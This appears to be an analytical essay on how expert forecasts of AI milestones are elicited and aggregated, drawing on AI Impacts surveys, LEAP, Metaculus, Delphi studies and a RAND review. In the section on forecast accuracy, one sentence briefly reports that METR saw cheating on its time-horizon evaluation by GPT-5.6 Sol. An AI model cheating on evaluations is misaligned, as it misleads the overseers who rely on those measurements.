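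The anchor could instead be in the fixed-probabilities question. Someone who has to say how many years a milestone will take may count up from today and stop too soon, or may feel that 20 and 40 years are about equally far away. In the simple model of anchoring, with today as the anchor, someone who moves half the distance to their unanchored estimate would answer 5 years instead of 10 and 20 instead of 40, which matches the HLMI medians. For FAOL, however, the 10% point moves only from 50 years to 40, so the same person would have to move four fifths of the distance rather than half.

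Another description fits all of these answers about equally well. People asked about a named date seem to cut the odds to about a third. For HLMI, the odds implied by the fixed-probabilities line are 2.7 times those given by the fixed-years half at 10 years, 2.3 times at 20 years and 3.3 times at 40 years. For FAOL, they are 2.7 times as high at 50 years. People given a date may look for reasons why the milestone wouldn't have happened by then, while people asked how long it will take may think about how it will happen. This explanation is a guess, and the pattern itself is only suggestive because several of the odds depend on straight lines between medians.

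Respondents who think the milestone may never come could also produce this gap. When given fixed probabilities and asked for years, they might, like the invented sceptic, say when it would come if it came at all, which would make their dates earlier. In the raw answers, the mean number of years until a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000, so at least one person must have typed an enormous number, perhaps to mean "never".

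If this were the whole explanation, the ratio of the fixed-years probability to the fixed-probabilities one would be the same at every date, and would equal the chance that the milestone ever happens. For HLMI the ratio rises from 43% at 10 years to 65% at 40. The explanation fits the retail question even less well. Half of the fixed-years respondents gave at least a 90% chance by 2073, which leaves at most 10% for "never", yet the fixed-years group still put the 50% point much later than the fixed-probabilities group did.

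The survey therefore counts against splitting probability equally and avoiding high probabilities as main causes, and it suggests that neither the offered years nor "never" explains the later dates on its own. It doesn't show whether people lower the probabilities for dates they are given or compress the timescale when they supply the dates themselves. Random assignment shows that the two halves differ, but not which half's answers are closer to what the researchers believe. AI Impacts could learn more by asking some respondents about 5, 10 and 20 years and others about 20, 50 and 100, and by asking everyone for the probability of "never".

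### Every task, but not every job?

HLMI and FAOL give a second check on the answers. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. FAOL should then come no later than HLMI. In every survey it came much later:

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
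| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

This resembles the contradiction an elicitor looks for in an interview, when an expert gives a later date for an easier milestone than for a harder one. But AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL, so no respondent contradicted themselves, and nobody could show the two groups the discrepancy between their answers and ask for a revision.

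Differences between the questions could explain some of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Respondents who got the FAOL question could allow for wars and other disasters, which would lower their probabilities. The median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If disruption alone explained this difference, and always prevented FAOL, the probability of disruption would have to be about 93%.

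The questions leading up to FAOL seem a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. So they reached FAOL with a specific difficult job in mind, and usually a late date for it. People who answered about "every task" had no such prompt and may have pictured an AI system that is good at most things. Researchers could easily test this by asking half of the HLMI group to name the hardest task first.

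Some people also misread the definition. Both questions include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. Researchers filling in the survey could overlook the instruction too, especially since the word "labor" brings adoption to mind.

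Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They would regard it as a framing effect to the extent that both questions refer to the same event, but they allow that respondents may see the two as less closely connected. Even so, the answers fail a consistency check. Anyone who relies on the HLMI date has to explain why researchers give much later dates when they think about jobs. The difference in definitions isn't enough to explain this, because the definitions imply the opposite order.

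Forecasts depend heavily on both the wording and the framing of the question. For a date 20 years after the survey, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance when asked with fixed probabilities and a 30% chance when asked with fixed years. With fixed years, the median chance for full automation of labor (FAOL) by the same date was 2%.

### A curve through three answers

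Three answers don't make a complete curve, so Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Gamma distributions are a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative, such as waiting times. Two numbers determine each curve, one for its shape and one for its scale, so it can pass through any two points where the later date has the higher probability, but usually not through three.

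A gamma curve can sometimes fit all three answers closely. One that passes very close to the medians of 5 years for 10% and 20 years for 50% gives about 88% at 50 years, close to the 90% that people stated. Some respondents' answers fit less well. Adamczewski found that the curve tended to match two answers well and ignore the third. In the worst cases he shows, the ignored answer was always the one at 10% or 90%. One respondent had given a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

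This happened because the fitting minimised the squared errors in probability:

Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability and p̂ᵢ is the curve's probability for the same date. By this measure, turning 90% into 99.98% is about as bad as turning 50% into 60%. But the first change leaves a chance of 1 in 5,000 that the milestone takes longer, when the respondent had said 1 in 10. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, which is

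−Σ [pᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)]

It penalises a change from 90% to 99.98% about 26 times as heavily as one from 50% to 60%, with both penalties measured relative to a perfect fit.

A curve can fit an expert's fixed-year answers closely and still understate the chance they give to "later or never". Suppose the survey form had asked the invented expert, at the start of October 2026, for probabilities by the ends of 2027, 2029 and 2032, and the expert had answered 35%, 65% and 85%. One gamma curve comes within two percentage points of all three answers, but it gives a 99% chance by the end of 2040, which leaves 1% for "later or never". The expert gave that outcome 8% on the wheel.

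The choice of curve affects the estimated 50% date even more when people's answers stop well short of 50%, because that date is then extrapolated. A respondent who gave the median fixed-years answers for FAOL would assign it a 2% chance within 20 years and 10% within 50. A gamma curve through those two points reaches 50% after about 158 years, while a lognormal curve, another common choice for waiting times, reaches it after about 229 years.

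The overall curve barely moved when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three answers, or when he separately changed the measure of error. This is probably partly because most of the original fits were acceptable, but he says he doesn't fully understand it. The fitted curves can therefore badly misrepresent an individual's answers without changing the headline date much, and the date depends more on how the individual forecasts are combined.

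### A date that neither half gave

Grace and colleagues averaged all respondents' probabilities at each date, across both framings. This gives the headline 50% date of 2047 for HLMI, 24 years after the survey. The 50% date was 17 years away for the half of respondents given fixed probabilities and 34 years away for the half given fixed years. Combining the framings may be a sensible compromise if one gives dates that are too early and the other gives dates that are too late. But if one is about right, adding the other makes the forecast worse.

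An average can also hide disagreement between people. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%, so an average near 50% would describe almost nobody. The confidence band around the published curve shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, and that precision comes from the large sample. A band that contained 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole graph.

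Other ways of averaging also have problems. When dates are averaged, a few enormous answers dominate the result. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310, compared with a median of 20. Some statisticians recommend the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities than the ordinary average does. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2%. If the 1% becomes 0.1%, it falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary average only falls from 5.5% to about 5%. But this method fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

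Adamczewski settles on the median respondent at each date, though he has very little confidence that this is an improvement. He also combines HLMI and FAOL and gives them equal weight. His dates for the three curves are:

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

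His 50% date for FAOL is slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. The average doesn't reach 80% until 2843. If more than a fifth of people stay close to zero for centuries, the average can't reach 80% until some of their probabilities rise, however certain everyone else is. The median doesn't depend on how far away the sceptics are, so it reaches 80% in 2103 even with FAOL included, but it also makes the group look more certain than it is.

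His main reason for combining HLMI and FAOL is that readers tend to remember only one date. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Grace noted in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the headline figure "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers.

A combined date of 2073 stops people from choosing the earlier answer, but it also turns an unexplained contradiction into a single number that looks like a forecast. Adamczewski acknowledges the stricter view that expert opinion on these questions is "undefined or unstable", but replies that useful results require some aggregation. He recommends giving at least two points on the curve instead of the median year, along with the range of opinion. For automation by 2048, for example, the middle half of experts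 gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

That range reflects both real disagreement and the way the questions were framed, so the results for each framing should appear beside it. Otherwise, someone who plans around 2047 can't tell that the same survey would have produced 2040 if everyone had given dates, or 2057 if everyone had given probabilities.

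## What could these interviews add to today's AI forecasts?

Researchers answer AI Impacts' surveys alone, filling in a form once. More recent projects use parts of the interview, such as written reasons, second rounds and separate questions for events that may never happen. None of the projects below uses a probability wheel, and there may be no published AI forecast from a full wheel interview.

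### How do forecasters answer now?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, launched a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, along with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

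For many quantities, LEAP asks experts for the median and quartiles in a given year. The median expert gave a median of 18% and a lower quartile of 9% for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. These are fixed-fractile questions, even though the year is given, because the expert supplies the values. For events, LEAP gives dates and asks for probabilities, as in the fixed-value method.

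The form also shows background information, often including a past figure, which can act as an anchor. For work hours, the figure was 2%, from an early version of a paper whose later version supports about 4.1%. An expert who expected a ninefold rise would answer 18% starting from 2%, but 37% starting from 4.1%. Murphy and colleagues disclose the correction. The answers don't show how many experts reasoned this way, but an elicitor could have asked them.

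Metaculus, a forecasting website, scores its users' forecasts once the outcome is known. On a question about a date, users generally shape a whole probability curve, so the question doesn't fix the dates or the probabilities. The community's combined forecast is public and can also anchor users' forecasts.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method with 272 experts between September and November 2025. To judge how much harm 24 AI risks would do within five years, experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity, much as experts in SHELF spread chips over bins. In the second and third rounds, they saw histograms of the group's answers, other experts' anonymous reasons, and a form prefilled with their own earlier answers. Prefilling saves time, but experts may leave an answer unchanged either because they still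 believe it or because they are too busy to reconsider it.

The levels fail the clairvoyance test. After a pilot, the researchers raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" harm from $10 billion to $100 billion, but "severe" still ended at $10 billion. A clairvoyant who foresaw a loss of $50 billion wouldn't know where to put it, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. People may also be drawn towards giving each of the five levels 20 points. The average probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, and some of that could come from the drift towards equal shares that O'Hagan saw in his question about Olympic medals.

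*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) comes closer to an interview. It uses the IDEA protocol to estimate the parameters of risk models. Experts give written reasons for their first estimates, then discuss mainly the points where they disagree.

| Project | What the question fixes | What the forecaster sees | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Probabilities for quantities, dates for events | Background, often with a past figure | Written reasons, scores when outcomes are known |
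| Metaculus | Usually neither | Their own curve and the community's forecast | Scores when outcomes are known |
| Delphi study of AI risks | Five levels of severity | The group's answers and reasons, their own earlier answers | Two chances to revise |
| AI risk modelling with IDEA | Neither: experts give a range, a best guess and their confidence | The risk model, then a summary of the discussion | Written reasons, one revision |

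### AGI in two steps

LEAP has a good way to handle a milestone that may never come. In spring 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then gave dates assuming this would happen.

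According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert answered 80% to the first question. The median answers to the second were 2039, 2050 and 2065 for the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the overall curve:

| Date | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
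|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall curve reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058 if straight lines join the points. A reader who hears only "2050" will think the experts expect AGI seven or eight years sooner than their answers imply. This mistake is easy to make because the institute's heading gives 2050 without the condition, which appears in the text below.

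Strictly, analysts should multiply each expert's two answers together before combining results across experts, because the product of two group medians may not match any expert's view. Doing so would also show how many experts, like the invented sceptic described earlier, have no overall median before 2100.

The remaining 20% covers AGI after 2100, no AGI at all, and a panel that can't agree. An interviewer could ask for the probability of each. Asking about the panel separately matters because an expert might be confident about the technology but doubt that the panel could agree.

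### What did 23% mean?

LEAP had already misreported the answers to one question. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would pick each as the best match in December 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The first version of the white paper reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

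A share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is then

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

but the median share is 10%, because that is the result in four cases out of five. One belief therefore gives 20%, 24% or 10%, depending on what the expert takes the question to be. At least one superforecaster on the panel later wrote that he had answered the simpler question about the world.

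Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected mainly to the survey's scenarios. The slow scenario included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Someone who expected less progress than that had no matching scenario, and the label "slow" might have made the forecast seem cautious.

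The institute corrected its text, which now describes the 23% as the expected share of panellists. It defended the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. This is reasonable, and the question passes the clairvoyance test. But most readers wanted to know what the experts believed about AI, so the institute needed a second question. An elicitor who asked experts to restate the question in their own words would probably have noticed the confusion in the first few interviews.

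### What would an interviewer find out?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a co-author of the LEAP paper, explains two of his answers. The conversation took place after he made his forecasts and involved no bets, but it does much of what the first phases of an elicitation interview are meant to do.

One question asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. There are seven of these mathematical problems, and one has been solved. Mayland read the rules and found that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. He therefore gave a probability of only 2% for 2027, followed by 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

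The rule has become more important since then. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) mentions a September claim by OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven. Even if that claim were a full solution and mathematicians accepted it, the Clay Institute couldn't recognise it before late 2028. Two experts who agreed about the mathematics could still assign very different probabilities to 2027 if only one knew the rule.

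Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, while the panel's median was roughly 20%. He had given a lot of weight to a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Others may have missed the statement or discounted it. An interviewer can find out whether the gap comes from different information, which a survey doesn't record.

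The other question was about self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips. LEAP supplied a starting figure of 0.27% for late 2024. Doubling that figure every year gives Mayland's medians of 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He also considered how he might be wrong, for instance if an accident led to stricter regulation. One year without growth would halve his 2030 figure, so an elicitor would want to know how likely he thought such a year was and whether the 17.3% allowed for it.

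The same kind of question would help with the invented milestone. On 8 May 2026, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A working month of 160 hours is 5.7 doublings away. The invented expert's median, the end of 2028, then implies a doubling about every five and a half months:

| Time per doubling | One working month at 80% success |
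|---|---|
| 4.2 months | May 2028 |
| 5.6 months | End of 2028 |
| 7 months | September 2029 |
| 12 months | January 2032 |

The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The panel's tasks could be messier than METR's and the trend could bend, so none of these dates is a forecast by itself. But an expert who sees the table has to choose a pace or explain why the trend doesn't apply.

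LEAP's own answers show what checking a forecast with a second question could reveal. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But when LEAP asked when it would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030. Together, the two answers imply that the doubling time jumps to between two and a half and just over three years as soon as 2026 ends.

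The superforecasters' answers of 3.5 hours and 2028 imply a milder slowdown, to between 10 and 20 months. Some experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, or may doubt that METR can keep measuring such long tasks. Others may have found 2030 a natural year to name. These answers are group medians, so an elicitor would have to compare each expert's own two answers and ask about the difference.

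LEAP already records how forecasts change over time, which interviews could also do. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 8 stands for a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants changed their answer by no more than one level, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. An elicitor's notes could add which events or arguments changed participants' minds, and why some raised their forecasts and others lowered them after the same nine months of news.

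### What would it cost?

At 45 minutes a quantity, interviewing 20 experts about five milestones takes

20 × 5 × 0.75 = 75 hours

or three and three quarter hours for each expert. If no session lasts more than an hour, each expert would need at least four. The elicitor also has to prepare, agree on definitions and write up the notes, which could easily double the work.

LEAP's experts spend a median of 44 minutes on a whole survey. If all 339 took that long, one monthly survey would use about 250 hours of expert time, more than three times as much as the interviews. But experts can all answer a survey at the same time, whereas a single elicitor would need two full working weeks just to conduct the interviews. Trained elicitors' time is therefore likely to be scarcer than experts' time.

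Interviewing 20 people also tells us little about a field with this much disagreement. If experts' probabilities for a milestone have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average of 20 experts has a margin of error of about 13 points, compared with just over one point for 2,000 survey replies. But a larger sample only reduces sampling error, and the two framings in the 2023 survey still produced different forecasts despite thousands of replies.

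Murphy and colleagues estimate that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variation in LEAP's forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. A large survey measures the disagreement better than interviews would, but the 49% depends on the quartiles that experts type into the form. If they put these too close together, as Staël von Holstein and Matheson would expect, their own uncertainty accounts for more than 49% of the variation.

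Researchers could interview a random sample of people who have already taken the survey. If 20 panellists gave much wider distributions in the interviews than they had typed in, readers would have a reason to distrust the width of everyone else's. The interviews would show roughly how large the problem is, but wouldn't give a precise correction.

Collecting forecasts entirely by post or online is cheaper than interviewing experts, but *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* notes that in clinical trials this approach often gets few responses and leaves little room to help the experts. It suggests video calls when people can't meet, which would also suit AI researchers on several continents.

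### Could a language model ask the questions?

A language model could conduct hundreds of interviews at once. *Beyond the Resumé* (2026) describes a system with a similar format, in which one model interviews a job applicant while another keeps a probability distribution over the applicant's level in each skill and updates it after every answer. The interviewer tries to ask questions that will narrow these distributions.

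However, the distribution there is the model's estimate of the applicant. An elicitor needs the expert's opinion, and a model that filled gaps with its own estimates would distort the result. There may not yet be a published case of a language model interviewing experts about AI milestones. The manual's computer interviews produced narrow distributions, which is a reason to test such a system first on quantities with known answers.

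Some researchers let language models replace the experts. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tested this in several fields and found that the models' intervals contained the true value far too rarely. Larger models were more accurate, but reasoning more before answering did not consistently help. Conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals according to how far earlier ones missed, helped considerably. However, it needs questions with known answers, and AI milestones provide few of them.

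*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop summary, reports both concern about the lack of evidence for simulated experts and a strong desire to test them. Even if simulated experts prove accurate, their curves won't show what human experts believe, so they can't replace interviews meant to find that out.

### When the expert is wrong

Suppose an expert is sure that the 80% horizon doubles every 12 months, which puts their median for the invented milestone at January 2032. The wheel and the interval technique agree, and the expert sees no advantage in either side of any verification bet. If the horizon actually doubles every seven months, the milestone arrives in September 2029, more than two years before the median that the elicitor accurately recorded.

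The error in a forecast has two parts:

forecast − outcome = (forecast − belief) + (belief − outcome)

A good interview reduces the first part. It may also reduce the second a little, because the questions make people think and the elicitor can bring up facts they have overlooked. But when the two parts point in opposite directions, removing the first can make the forecast worse. For example, if a hasty online form had led the same expert to type 2030, that answer would have been closer.

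Forecasts that people can already score show how large the second part may be. AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked when AI would be able to do 32 fairly narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a top-40 song. The median answers implied that about nine would be feasible by early 2023, and by one count ten were. The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score,

(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

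where pᵢ is the probability for a task and oᵢ is 1 if AI could do it and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The researchers' median answers scored 0.21. If every date had been one and a half times as far away, the score would have been 0.26, and if every date had been that much nearer, 0.29.

So the researchers had the overall pace about right, though they expected too little progress in text and code and too much in games and robotics. The score is sensitive to individual verdicts, however, and changing two of them moved it from 0.19 to 0.21. The survey also asked when a task would be *feasible* for a leading laboratory that tried for a year, which is hard to judge when nobody tries. The researchers put a 90% chance on AI beating people at Angry Birds within six years, and this counted as a miss, probably because no laboratory cared enough.

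Later forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, at least on benchmarks. LEAP's median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, more than four years early. The institute had earlier found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

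On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, the median expert in 2025 expected a score of 75% by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The forecast was for the easier tiers, so this result doesn't formally settle it, but 75% now looks much too low.

The median forecast of 3.4 hours for METR's best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 has not resolved yet. Within 18 days of the survey's start, Mythos had closed more than four fifths of the gap between the old record and that forecast. The final figure can't be below 3 hours and 6 minutes, and with more than seven months of the year left, the forecast already looked low. Cheating of the kind METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol could make it hard to agree on the final figure.

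A probability wheel probably wouldn't have helped with any of these benchmarks, because the experts could have stated their medians accurately and still underestimated progress. A better interview might have given them wider upper tails, which would have helped anyone preparing for fast progress.

### RAND's objections

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, makes a broader case against relying on experts' predictions of when AGI will arrive. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it, and success with short, well-defined questions may not carry over to this one. AI researchers know the field but may be poor forecasters, while superforecasters forecast well but may not know the field, and there is no evidence on how much weight to give each group. The researchers who answer surveys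 may also be unusually optimistic about their field.

RAND also cites an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked, although the data were limited. LEAP's conditional median of 2050, given in 2026, fits this pattern, but Metaculus's median does not, since by early 2026 it had moved to about 2033, seven years away, under a definition that is easier to meet than most. An elicitor could ask experts what date they would have given five years ago and what they have learned since, which may be hard to answer for someone whose date always stays 20 years ahead.

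An interview can deal with some of RAND's other complaints, such as vague definitions and sensitivity to framing. But it can't supply a track record, and it makes the selection problem worse if only the most interested experts agree to four sessions.

The review also mixes up two definitions of HLMI. Its passage on framing effects describes HLMI as doing most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey, but the review pairs it with dates from the 2023 survey, where HLMI meant doing every task. The review gives the right definition elsewhere. Language models drafted most of its text, with people directing and checking.

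RAND trusts the general shift towards earlier dates more than any particular year, because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved the same way. This agreement is some evidence, but RAND also warns that forecasters share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be related. An expert who changed their forecast from 2045 to 2035 after reading Metaculus adds little to what Metaculus already showed. Interviewers could find out how often this happens by asking experts how they arrived at their dates.

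The review also calls for forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different policy. A government can't learn from a single probability for 2029 whether its actions would make a difference. The invented expert gave separate probabilities with and without restrictions on training, which come much closer to answering that question.
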